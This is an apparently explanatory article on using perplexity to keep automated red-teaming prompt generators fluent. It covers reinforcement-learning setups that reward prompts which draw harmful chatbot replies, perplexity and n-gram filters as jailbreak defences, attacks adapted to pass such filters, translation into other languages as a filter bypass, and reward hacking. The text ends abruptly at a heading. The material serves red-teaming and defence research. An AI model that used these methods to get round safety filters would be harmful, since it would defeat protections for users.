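# Perplexity as a measure of fluency in adversarial prompt generation, and its limits as the only training signal

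## Adversarial prompt generators and how they are trained

An adversarial prompt generator is a language model that developers train to write inputs that make another model, the target, misbehave. Red teaming is the search for such failures so that they can be fixed before users encounter them, and many of the test prompts used to red team AI chatbots now come from these generators. Researchers often keep the prompts readable by using perplexity, a score that is lower when a language model finds a text more predictable. Training a generator requires a number to raise or lower, and perplexity is a tempting choice because it takes little compute.

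### Tokens, probabilities and refusal

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "The capital of France is", a competent model puts most of its probability on "Paris" and almost none on "ladder". To write, the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, and its perplexity is the inverse of their geometric mean. A model can also compute these numbers for text it did not write, so one model can score the output of another.

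Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, so that it learns to continue whatever text it receives. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on narrower data. For a chatbot, these data are requests paired with suitable replies, and the result is called an instruction-tuned model, as Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Toxic Can You Get?* To make the model safer, developers commonly remove harmful material from the training data and fine-tune the model on safe responses to harmful prompts, as Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*. With enough of this fine-tuning, the model tends to refuse such prompts. Many developers also add guardrails, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs.

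A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. The prompt generator in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld et al., 2024) found prompts that drew toxic replies even from a version of Meta's LLaMA2 that had been heavily fine-tuned on human preferences.

### The red-teaming loop

People wrote test prompts by hand at first, and still write some that way. Human testers are inventive but slow and expensive. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) proposed using a language model to write the prompts, and most later work on trained generators builds on their design. Their target was a chatbot based on DeepMind's Gopher model, with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The generator was also Gopher, with different instructions. A smaller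 model, which they had fine-tuned on conversations labelled as offensive or not, judged the chatbot's replies.

The generator writes a prompt, the target responds to it, and the judge scores the response for harm. In training, an algorithm then uses the score to update the generator, and the cycle repeats. Without any training, Perez and colleagues' generator wrote half a million conversation-opening questions, of which 3.7% drew a reply that the judge counted as offensive. The rate was low, but it amounted to 18,444 failures.

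The usual aim of the training fits on one line. Write x for the prompt, y for the target's response and r(x, y) for the judge's harm score. The generator should maximise

E[ r(x, y) ],

the expected harm score, where E stands for the average over the prompts that the generator writes and the responses that the target gives to them.

Reinforcement learning is the standard way to raise this average. The generator writes a batch of prompts, each prompt receives a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the generator to make the token choices in higher-reward prompts more probable. This requires only the rewards, without example prompts to imitate or access to the target model's internals.

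In reinforcement learning terms, *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing such generators, treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The judge supplies the reward after the target replies to the finished prompt. A learned judge that does this is called a reward model. Hong and colleagues used a hate-speech classifier in their experiments, while recent systems tend to use a general-purpose language model with a written rubric.

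### Why fluency entered

Maximizing E[ r(x, y) ] puts no constraint on the form of the prompt, so any string of tokens will do if the response to it scores high. Generators trained on harm scores either collapsed onto a handful of prompts or drifted towards gibberish.

Perez and colleagues documented the collapse in some detail by varying the strength of a KL penalty, which grows as the generator's distribution over texts moves away from that of a frozen reference model. Their reference model was the generator before reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of replies that their judge classified as offensive and the share of three-word sequences in the questions that were unique, a rough measure of variety.

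| Generator | Offensive replies | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| No training, instructions only | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.4 | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.3 | 42.3% | 23.3% |

With the weakest KL penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the generator had settled on one kind of question that worked. Hong and colleagues give a likely explanation, which is that once a few prompts succeed, reinforcement learning makes those prompts more probable, and the reward gives no incentive to explore others. A heavier KL penalty preserves variety, but it also keeps the generator close to a reference model that may be poor at red teaming, so fewer prompts succeed.

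These were still readable questions, and Perez and colleagues describe the output of all their methods as fluent. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a worse case, with a generator trained from GPT-2-large, a small and by then old model. The reward had a second term that encouraged variety among the prompts. Without that term, the generator produced prompts made almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the target's completions were toxic. With it, the judge marked 31% of completions as toxic, against under 1% without adversarial prompts, but some of the prompts repeated words and phrases in a way that no person would write. In a separate experiment on false statements, a poorly matched classifier rewarded nonsense.

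Red teams have two reasons to prefer fluent prompts even when garbled ones work. Perez and colleagues wanted well-formed language because they were looking for failures that ordinary users might run into, and ordinary users don't type random strings of characters. Lee and colleagues add that simple filters easily catch unnatural prompts, so such prompts reveal little about a system that has a filter. Both reasons seem sound to me only for some purposes, because a developer worried about determined attackers on an unfiltered model has reason to care about garbled prompts too.

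The common remedy was to put the KL penalty into the objective itself:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(generator ‖ reference model),

where β sets the weight of the penalty. Perez and colleagues introduced the penalty to stop the generator from collapsing onto a single prompt. Hong and colleagues, writing two years later, describe its purpose as keeping the prompts close to natural language. One term thus does two jobs, and it does the second more reliably. A generator can stay within reach of ordinary English and still ask the same question thousands of times.

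Other teams added a direct check on the prompt. *RedTopic* (2025) includes a score from a separate gibberish classifier, because a generator trained to earn a high reward may collapse into meaningless output. Zheng and colleagues treat gibberish as a constraint, so the generator maximises its reward while keeping the average gibberish cost below a fixed limit. They also found the KL penalty essential for effective fine-tuning.

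Hong and colleagues began from a GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters, which was not very fluent to begin with, but recent generators usually start as instruction-tuned models that already write well. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) starts from Qwen3-8B, an openly available model that has itself undergone safety training. The reward has no fluency term. It is −0.2 for output from which no prompt can be extracted, 0 for a well-formatted prompt that fails and 1 for one that succeeds. On the kinds of failure covered in training, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful, rose from 33.89% before training to 85% after it. On other kinds, judged by rule-based detectors instead of a language model, it rose only from 20.87% to 29.35%. The researchers saw little sign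 of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting errors in the scoring, and they describe the prompts as complex and detailed.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft take more precautions. Their generators also start from instruction-tuned or reasoning models. The main reward depends only on the target's response and gives the generator no direct feedback on its own writing, so they add a second reward, which a language model assigns to the prompt for coherence, among other things. They keep a KL penalty in the objective. The generator sometimes answers the harmful request itself, possibly in perfectly fluent text, instead of writing a prompt about it. They guard against this failure, which GPT-2 would not have been capable of.

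Readability is less of a concern for a generator that starts out fluent, provided that training preserves its fluency, but collapse remains a problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the prompts still become less varied over training, and that two recent techniques meant to prevent this did not solve the problem. *Active Attacks* (2025) found that several earlier training methods, including one that explicitly rewards novelty, converged on prompts from a single category of harm, while the paper's own method reached six of eleven categories.

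### Four roles for perplexity

Perplexity can enter this process in several places, and they make very different demands on it.

Perplexity has the least influence when researchers only report it afterwards. They train or search using some other score, then use perplexity to describe the resulting prompts. Corbo and colleagues also assessed fluency afterwards, but with human raters. Their system repeatedly rephrased prompts to elicit more toxic responses, and the raters later judged how natural the prompts looked. A poor measurement at this stage can mislead readers, but it doesn't change the prompts.

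A defender can use perplexity as a filter by computing it for incoming text and rejecting anything above a threshold. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on protecting Google's model from instructions hidden in material such as emails, this defence should work only against prompts that people cannot make sense of, and it may reject innocent text, since code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. A red team can filter its own prompts in a similar way. Lee and colleagues kept a prompt for the second stage of their training only if it cleared two thresholds, one for toxicity and one for its likelihood under a reference model. Once a prompt passes a perplexity filter, lowering its perplexity further brings no benefit.

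Using perplexity as one term in a reward brings such a gain. *ASTPrompter* (2024) combines it with scores for unsafe content. In the first stage of their training, Lee and colleagues multiply a toxicity score by the prompt's likelihood under the reference model, each raised to a power that sets its weight. The weights proved hard to set. They show three grammatical prompts with nearly equal toxicity scores, all close to the maximum. The logarithm of the likelihood term was about −83 and −88 for two of them and −26 for the third. The total reward therefore heavily favoured the third, although all three were valid English. Part of the gap is probably due to length, because this likelihood covers the whole text and every extra token lowers it. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over tokens.

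The remaining possibility is to make perplexity the whole reward. The generator's score would then come from the scoring model alone, and neither the judge nor the target's responses would affect training. Lee and colleagues warn against a similar setting when they discuss their weights. They expect that too much emphasis on likelihood would make the generator optimize only for naturalness and stop producing prompts that draw toxic responses. The question here is whether perplexity can serve as the only training signal, and what a generator would learn from it.

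## What perplexity measures and how it is calculated

Researchers agree on the formula for perplexity but differ on what they put into it, so two teams can correctly score the same prompt and report figures that differ by a factor of ten or more. The details of the calculation matter more in training than in a results table, because a generator trained on perplexity alone would learn to do whatever lowers it.

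### The formula

Take a text of N tokens and a scoring model, which is the language model whose probabilities go into the calculation. Write p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎) for the probability that this model gives the i-th token once it has read all the tokens before it. The perplexity of the text is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎) ),

the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token.

Suppose a text has four tokens and the scoring model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2. The product of these is 0.0025, and its inverse is 400. The perplexity is the fourth root of 400, or 4.47. Logarithms give the same result, since the average of the four natural logarithms is −1.498 and exp(1.498) is 4.47. Software uses logarithms because the product of several hundred small probabilities is too close to zero for a computer to store accurately.

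Perplexity is usually read as an effective number of choices. A value of 4.47 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain at each step as if it were picking among 4.47 equally likely tokens. The notes *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* give two boundary cases. A model that assigns the text a probability of 1 has a perplexity of 1, and a model that gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary equal probability at every step has a perplexity of V.

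This reading has limits, because perplexity can exceed V if a text is full of tokens to which the model gives probabilities far below 1/V. One very improbable token can also outweigh many easy ones, at least in a short text. If the third token in the example had a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.1, the perplexity would rise from 4.47 to 25.1. If the model had been certain of that token, the perplexity would fall only to 2.5.

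The quantity inside the exponential is called cross-entropy. If a source produces texts with probabilities q and a model assigns them probabilities p, the cross-entropy is −Σ q(x) log p(x), the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the source's texts. Averaging the negative log-probability over the tokens of one text gives an estimate of the cross-entropy per token. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and the average for the four-token text is 2.16 bits per token. A compression program that used the model's predictions would need about 2.16 bits to store each token of that text.

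Developers minimise the same cross-entropy when they first train a language model. They adjust the model's parameters to make a fixed text more probable, whereas a red team scoring prompts keeps the model fixed and varies the prompts. Perplexity became a standard measure for comparing models on a shared text, where a lower score means better prediction. Whether a lower score also indicates a better text is an empirical question, because the formula does not guarantee it.

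Many papers report log-perplexity, which leaves out the final exponential. A log-perplexity of 3.067 corresponds to a perplexity of about 21.5 if the logarithm is natural, but 8.4 if it is base 2. Adding a fixed amount to log-perplexity multiplies perplexity by a fixed factor, so an increase of 0.69 in natural log-perplexity doubles the perplexity.

Published formulas for perplexity need checking. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested perplexity filters on chatbots in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They describe log-perplexity as an average, but the first formula they print is a sum that isn't divided by length. Taken literally, it would give the four-token text a perplexity of 400, and the score would rise with every added token. The formula for their filter, a few lines later, does divide by length.

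### The scoring model and its tokenizer

A text's perplexity depends on the model that scores it. In a perplexity filter, the target model can score the prompts it receives. Jain and colleagues did this with five chatbots. For each one, they set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity the chatbot gave to any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English, so that the filter would block none of those requests. They then ran the same ordinary instructions through each filter. Falcon-Instruct's filter passed 97.3% of them and Vicuna's passed 88.9%.

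Whoever runs the target model can use it to score perplexity with little extra computation. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* points out that a chatbot computes the token probabilities anyway, so a filter might add no computation if engineers build it properly. A red team outside the company can do the same only if the developer gives it access to the probabilities.

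Many teams use a small separate model instead, often GPT-2, which anyone can download and which gives the same yardstick for every target. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) prints GPT-2's perplexity for three short sentences:

| Sentence | GPT-2 perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
| This film is goodd | 1044.97 |

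One extra letter multiplies the perplexity by more than seven, because these sentences are only a few tokens long and a single unlikely token changes the average a lot. The absolute values also take getting used to, since 137 sounds high for a sentence that any English speaker might write.

The choice of small model also affects the results. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) uses perplexity to detect machine-written text, and normally computes it with GPT-Neo. Repeating the experiments with GPT-2, which was trained on a smaller and more heavily English body of text, raised the false alarm rate by about six percentage points, and detection worsened most on texts in several languages. The method still ranked the same against its main competitors, so conclusions about which of two methods is better may hold when a different model computes perplexity, even if the scores change.

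A third possibility is to combine several scorers, in the hope that their quirks cancel out. A plain average of raw perplexities works poorly because the largest value dominates. If a prompt's perplexity is 20 under one model and 200 under another, the average is 110. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 63. *Ask a Local* (2025), which compares several specialised models to find invented statements in an answer, rescales each model's perplexities so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the words of the question. The calculation skips up to five tokens at the start of the question, where perplexity is often high.

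Part of the mismatch between models comes from the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The formula divides by the number of tokens, and that number varies between tokenizers for the same text. Suppose three models all give a text a total probability of 0.0025. The perplexity is 20 for a model whose tokenizer splits the text into two tokens, 4.47 for one that splits it into four, and 2.11 for one that splits it into eight. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, make a related point with models that have learned nothing and give every token the same probability. Such a model's perplexity equals the size of its vocabulary, so the model with the smallest vocabulary looks best.

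The common remedy is to divide by a unit of the text that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as bytes. Bits per byte is the total negative log-probability of the text in bits, divided by its length in bytes. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for language models, uses it where vocabularies have to differ. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) converts it to perplexity per word by raising 2 to the power of bytes per word times bits per byte. At 5.5 bytes per word, one bit per byte corresponds to a per-word perplexity of about 45.

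Bits per byte still depends on the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo computed it for untrained models on English web text and found the lowest value at a vocabulary of around 24,000 tokens. Untrained models using two published tokenizers, each with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, differed by 0.88 bits per byte. They also prove that no metric can simultaneously give only the true distribution the best score, give identical predictions identical scores, and give all untrained models the same score. This matters when comparing scores from different models, but hardly matters for a red team that scores every prompt with one fixed model.

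### Which tokens count

After choosing a scorer, a team must decide which tokens to average over. Some automated attacks append a string to an unchanged request. The team can then score the whole prompt or only the appended string, and the two scores can differ greatly.

A 100-token prompt might contain 90 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1/10, and a run of 10 odd tokens, each with a probability of 1/1000. The ordinary tokens alone have a perplexity of 10 and the odd run alone has a perplexity of 1,000, but the whole prompt has a perplexity of 15.8, which would not stand out among ordinary prompts.

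A defender does not know in advance where an unusual run of tokens will appear, so filters usually compute perplexity separately for each short stretch, or window, of the prompt and keep the highest value. Jain and colleagues cut the text into consecutive blocks of ten tokens, while other filters slide the window along one token at a time. The table shows the results of several of these rules on the same 100 tokens.

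| What goes into the average | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| All 100 tokens | 15.8 |
| The 10 odd tokens alone | 1,000 |
| Worst sliding window of 10 | 1,000 |
| Worst sliding window of 20 | 100 |
| Worst separate block of 10, if the odd run falls half in one block and half in the next | 100 |

A rare surname or product code can raise the perplexity of a ten-token window in a normal sentence, so a filter that uses short windows needs a higher threshold or it will reject more innocent text. Across the five chatbots, Jain and colleagues found that 93.7% of ordinary instructions passed the whole-prompt filter and 91.1% passed the windowed one, although the windowed filter was slightly more lenient for two of the chatbots.

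Averaging over a large collection of texts causes a similar problem. Magnusson and colleagues warn that very common strings can dominate both perplexity and bits per byte, hiding smaller differences on everything else. They suggest averaging separately for each item in the vocabulary.

The score also depends on how much text the model has read before each token it scores. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a guide for programmers, tests a large version of GPT-2, which can take in 1,024 tokens at a time, on a standard set of articles. The perplexity was 19.44 when the articles were cut into separate 1,024-token pieces, each read with no earlier context, and 16.44 when the pieces overlapped so that almost every scored token had at least 512 tokens of context.

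Prompts usually fit in the model's context window, but a team must still choose whether to score an added string by itself or to let the model read the original request first and leave the request's tokens out of the average. A string that continues the subject of the request will normally have a lower perplexity the second way. The code in the Hugging Face guide leaves out the first token because nothing precedes it. Dropping the first token from the four-token example raises the perplexity from 4.47 to 5.85, though the effect would be negligible in a prompt of several hundred tokens.

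### N-gram perplexity

The scorer need not be a neural network. An n-gram model is a table of counts from a large body of text, and it predicts each token from the N − 1 tokens just before it:

P(next token | preceding N − 1 tokens) = C(preceding tokens followed by next token) / C(preceding tokens),

where C is the number of times a sequence occurs. With N = 2 it is a bigram model, which looks back by a single token. If "red" occurs 10,000 times in the corpus and "wine" follows it 300 times, the probability of "wine" after "red" is 0.03. N-gram perplexity is the ordinary formula with these probabilities in it.

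If a text contains a pair that never occurs in the corpus, that pair has a probability of zero and the text's perplexity is infinite. The simplest fix, add-one smoothing, adds one to the count of every possible pair. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an unseen pair beginning with "red" then has a probability of 1 in 42,000, and the probability of "red wine" drops to about 0.007. Smoothing distorts the probabilities a lot in a small corpus, but it barely affects common pairs in a very large one.

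Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, built a bigram model with add-one smoothing from one trillion tokens of text from parts of Dolma. Dolma is an open collection that includes web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts and computer code. Their filter slides an eight-token window along the prompt, calculates the perplexity of the seven token pairs in each window, and rejects the prompt if any window's perplexity reaches 38,276. They chose that threshold so that 99.9% of ten million windows of held-out natural text would fall below it. In their tests, the filter also passed 99.9% of a separate set of instructions written for chatbots and rejected all 95 of the gibberish strings, generated by an automated search, that they used to compare filter designs.

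A threshold of 38,276 would be far too lax for a neural scorer. It is higher than the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary of Llama 2, whose tokenizer Boreiko and colleagues used, so a window can be slightly less predictable than a uniform random draw and still pass. The filter works anyway because most random pairs of tokens are far rarer than 1 in 32,000. The 99.9% applies to windows, though, and a long prompt contains many more of them than a short one.

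Boreiko and colleagues give several reasons for preferring counts to a neural scorer. A count-based score doesn't depend on the target model, so they can compare attacks on different chatbots by one standard. A high score can be traced to particular pairs of tokens, and from there to the kinds of text in which those pairs do or don't occur. Looking up a count is fast and needs no graphics processor. They are also wary because an attacker can search for inputs that fool a neural scorer. Counting does not remove that risk, since they adapted existing attacks to pass their own filter and some still succeeded.

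A bigram model ignores all context except the preceding word. "I went to the end of the day that she is a lot of people" is meaningless, but every pair of neighbouring words in it is common. Even one more word of context improves prediction. For models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, perplexity on other articles from the paper falls from 962 with no context to 170 with one preceding word and 109 with two.

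Boreiko and colleagues tried values of N up to six and found that raising N made the filter worse. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion different pairs and 33 trillion different triples, so even a trillion tokens of text must leave most triples unseen. Good sentences then contain unseen sequences, and a threshold high enough to let them through also lets gibberish through.

Because the counts come from a corpus, the score also depends on the corpus's language, which here was officially English. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests into twelve languages. The filter rejected 0.3% of the English originals, 68.7% of the Finnish translations, 37.7% of the French and 29.0% of the German, but only 1.0% of the Russian, 0.3% of the Japanese and none of the Korean or Chinese. They sort the languages by how complex their word forms are, but Russian fits that pattern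 badly. Script fits better, since every language with a rejection rate above 1% uses the Latin alphabet. One plausible cause is the tokenizer, which was designed mainly for English and tends to break other scripts into very small pieces. Pairs of these pieces may be common enough to pass the filter almost regardless of what the text means.

The evidence on whether n-gram and neural scores agree is mixed. On the chatbot instructions, Boreiko and colleagues found that bigram perplexity correlated well with the perplexity from Llama 2. *Institutional Books* (2026), a project to clean up the text of scanned books, looked for a less compute-intensive substitute for the perplexity of Qwen3, a recent family of neural models. Scores from several n-gram models correlated closely with one another but not with Qwen3's, although they helped identify text with extremely high perplexity. The results may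 differ because short, clean instructions are very different from scanned books. Both results are compatible with using n-gram counts to catch gibberish, but the second is a reason not to use them for ranking ordinary prose.

### Comparing figures from different papers

The mean perplexity reported for a set of prompts also depends on the method of averaging. A few garbled prompts can dominate the ordinary mean. If one prompt scores 20 and another 1,000, the ordinary mean is 510, while averaging the logarithms and exponentiating the result gives 141.

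Perplexities from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same scoring model and tokenizer, scored the same part of the prompt after the same context, and averaged in the same way. Otherwise, the reliable way to compare them is to rescore all the prompts with one setup. If the prompts are not public, it helps to know what share of natural text has a higher perplexity than the prompts under the same scorer. That share still depends on the scorer and the choice of natural text, but it puts a bigram perplexity in the tens of thousands and a GPT-2 perplexity in the hundreds on a common scale.

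## How well perplexity tracks fluency

A scoring model computes perplexity exactly, but fluency depends on readers' judgement, so testing whether perplexity tracks fluency requires comparing it with human ratings. Computational linguists were making this comparison well before anyone trained prompt generators. Their results, and newer ones on test prompts, suggest that very high perplexity is a fairly good sign of garbled text, while low perplexity is much weaker evidence of fluent text.

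### Fluent, grammatical, meaningful and probable

People use "fluent" loosely for several properties, and a sentence can have one without the others. A sentence is grammatical if it follows the rules of the language. The linguist Noam Chomsky's example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but makes no sense, and reversing the word order makes it ungrammatical as well. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, treat grammaticality as a theoretical property that nobody can observe directly. Researchers can only ask speakers how acceptable a sentence is, and the answer depends on whether the sentence is plausible and easy to process, as well as on its grammaticality.

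Red teams use "fluency" to mean something close to acceptability. Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, define fluency as how natural a sentence seems to the person it addresses. They note that other papers call much the same thing naturalness, grammaticality or readability, with slightly different definitions.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that a sentence drawn at random from some source will be exactly that one. Lau and colleagues cite a sentence about hunting that occurs once among the almost five million sentences of the British National Corpus. Raters gave it 3.69 on a scale from 1 to 4, yet nobody would expect to find it in a second corpus of the same size. Lau and colleagues also compare "I saw a cat" with "I saw a yak", which are about equally acceptable, though the second is much less probable because "yak" is a rare word.

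No cut-off on sentence probability could separate good sentences from bad ones, because the number of good sentences is unlimited and only finitely many sentences can reach any positive cut-off. Probabilities sum to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a probability of 0.01 or more, for example. Perplexity avoids this problem by averaging over tokens, but a rare word such as "yak" still raises a sentence's perplexity.

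Fluency also differs from how likely a real user is to type a text. Users are likely to type "fix my cv pls" to a chatbot, though few readers would call it well formed, and unlikely to type a polished sentence from an encyclopaedia. A scoring model trained on books or web pages learns what is common in those sources, so a red team looking for failures that ordinary users might meet would need a scoring model trained on what those users type.

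### Correcting for rare words and length

Lau and colleagues machine-translated English sentences into another language and back, which introduced errors, to get sentences of varying quality. They collected 12 to 16 ratings per sentence from online workers and trained several kinds of language model on about 100 million words. For each model, they tried various ways of turning a sentence's probability into an acceptability score.

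One of these scores, SLOR (syntactic log-odds ratio), corrects for both length and word frequency:

SLOR(s) = [ log p(s) − log pᵤ(s) ] / |s|,

where p(s) is the probability that the model gives the sentence, |s| is its length in words and pᵤ(s) is the product of the overall frequencies of its words, ignoring context. SLOR is therefore the logarithm of a ratio between two perplexities, the one obtained from word frequencies alone and the one obtained from the full model. It is high when context makes the words much easier to predict.

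Kann and colleagues illustrate the correction with "He is a citizen of France" and "He is a citizen of Tuvalu". If "Tuvalu" is 1,000 times rarer than "France" overall, and the model also assigns it a probability 1,000 times lower at the end of this sentence, the six-word Tuvalu sentence has about 3.2 times the perplexity (the sixth root of 1,000), but the two SLOR scores are equal.

The table shows how strongly scores from Lau and colleagues' neural model correlated with average human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Log-probability per word is log-perplexity with the sign reversed. The last column shows how well one person's ratings match the average of everyone else's, estimated in two ways.

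| Source of the sentences | Total log-probability | Log-probability per word | SLOR | One person against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British National Corpus | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.67–0.71 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.74–0.78 |
| German Wikipedia | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.76–0.77 |
| Spanish Wikipedia | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.70–0.73 |

At a correlation of 0.39, the score accounts for about 15% of the variation in ratings. Correcting for word frequency helps in all four collections. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) looks back on this work and calls SLOR the most robust and successful of the scores.

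Kann and colleagues tested how well perplexity and related scores track fluency on 2,955 sentences that four automatic systems had shortened, each with three to five fluency ratings. Ignoring the sign, perplexity correlated with the ratings at 0.325, log-probability per word at 0.403 and SLOR at 0.454. The first two rank the sentences identically, because one is a monotonic transformation of the other. Perplexity does worse because this kind of correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and a few very large perplexities weaken the fit. Taking the logarithm of perplexity before comparing it with ratings reduces this effect.

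The correlations were weaker when Kann and colleagues looked at the output of one system at a time, ranging from 0.13 to 0.34 for log-probability per word. Part of the overall correlation therefore comes from telling good systems from bad ones. The raters also did not agree closely with one another, which limits how closely any automatic score could match their ratings.

### Why a better model does not solve the problem

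These experiments used small models by today's standards, and it would be natural to expect a stronger scorer to fix most of this. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a reason to doubt it. They write the probability of a string s as

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m),

summing over every message m that the writer might have intended and over g, which is 1 if the writer expressed the message grammatically and 0 if not. A string can thus be improbable because it contains an error or because few people would want to express that message. A better model estimates both parts more accurately but still reports only their combination.

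Hu and colleagues give an example in which GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to the grammatical "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth rarely write about several moons. They consider this reasonable, since a model that captures facts about the world should assign a higher probability to one moon than to several.

Perplexity tracks grammaticality much more closely when two strings convey nearly the same message and differ by a single error. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that all the models it examined gave the grammatical sentence in such pairs a higher probability on average. In Hu and colleagues' tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, differences in log-probability within pairs correlated with differences in human acceptability ratings. Across unpaired sentences,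 however, the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical strings overlapped heavily.

A language model's internal states may contain better information about grammar than its probabilities do. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal states as input, to recognise grammatical sentences. The probes did this better than string probability, and their scores correlated only moderately with it.

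Perplexity is most useful to a red team for choosing between two wordings of the same request. When prompts are on different subjects, perplexity also reflects how often people write about those subjects, so a clear question about an obscure hobby can score worse than a clumsy one about the weather.

### Length, repetition and punctuation

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, measured how much perplexity varied across text they had good reason to consider well written. They used GPT2-large to score 2,786 passages from WikiText-2, a collection drawn from Wikipedia articles that the site's editors had rated good or better. If perplexity measured quality, the values should have been fairly stable.

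Perplexity scores varied a great deal, especially for short passages. Most passages under 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000, and scores fell as passages grew longer, then became relatively stable beyond about 100 tokens. In one example, two sentences about the emperor Nero had perplexities of 77.3 and 187.9 when scored separately and 60.6 when scored together. The earlier sentence provides context that makes the later one easier to predict, although neither is better written than before.

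Wang and colleagues then damaged the passages by repeating their last few tokens, a common fault in machine-generated text. A measure of quality should give the damaged passages worse scores.

| Tokens repeated | Extra copies | Mean perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 412 | – |
| Last token | 1 | 235 | 70.2% |
| Last token | 12 | 34.9 | 0.4% |
| Last five tokens | 12 | 8.35 | 0% |
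| Last ten tokens | 1 | 35.7 | 2.4% |
| Last ten tokens | 12 | 4.84 | 0% |

When the last token was repeated once, perplexity rose in 70% of the passages, as it should have, but the mean fell by almost half. The standard deviation of the original perplexities was 3,546, more than eight times the mean, so a small number of extreme passages must have driven the mean. This discrepancy disappeared with further repeats. After twelve extra copies, perplexity was higher than before in only 0.4% of the passages.

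Wang and colleagues caution that repetition also makes a text longer, and longer texts tend to have lower perplexity. They report no control that adds the same number of sensible tokens, so their experiment can't fully separate the two effects. If the scoring model predicts every repeated token with near certainty, adding twelve such tokens lowers the perplexity of an 87-token passage from 30 to about 20, and that of a five-token passage from 5,000 to about 12. Much of the drop from 412 to 34.9 therefore probably came from very short passages, and the typical passage changed less. By contrast, twelve ten-token repeats would lower the perplexity of the 87-token passage from 30 to about 4.

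Punctuation also had a large effect. Removing only the final mark from each passage raised the mean perplexity from 169 to 280, and removing all punctuation raised it to 690. Yet a missing full stop makes little difference to a reader, and people often leave it out when they type to a chatbot. The starting mean is lower than 412 because this test used a differently filtered set of passages. The standard deviations were again several times the means.

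### Why people do not write the most probable text

There is a general reason to distrust very low perplexity, beyond the repetition results from GPT-2. The most probable sequence can look very different from a typical one. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and someone flips it 100 times. The single most probable sequence is 100 heads, yet its chance of occurring is about 3 in 10 million billion. A typical sequence has around 70 heads. The all-heads sequence has a per-flip perplexity of 1.43, and the typical one has a per-flip perplexity of 1.84.

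Even if a model matched human writing perfectly, ordinary human text would have a perplexity well above the minimum, because people sometimes choose less likely words and those choices add up over a long passage. One reason they choose them is that most writing is meant to tell readers something they could not have guessed, which is hard to do if every word is predictable.

Over part of the range, lower perplexity goes with worse writing. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, by Holtzman and colleagues, found that maximising likelihood led to highly predictable and repetitive output, according to the summary in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that the quality of generated text falls at very high likelihood. Corbo and colleagues give a similar warning and look for prompts whose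 perplexity is low but also close to that of human text.

### A comparison with 81 readers

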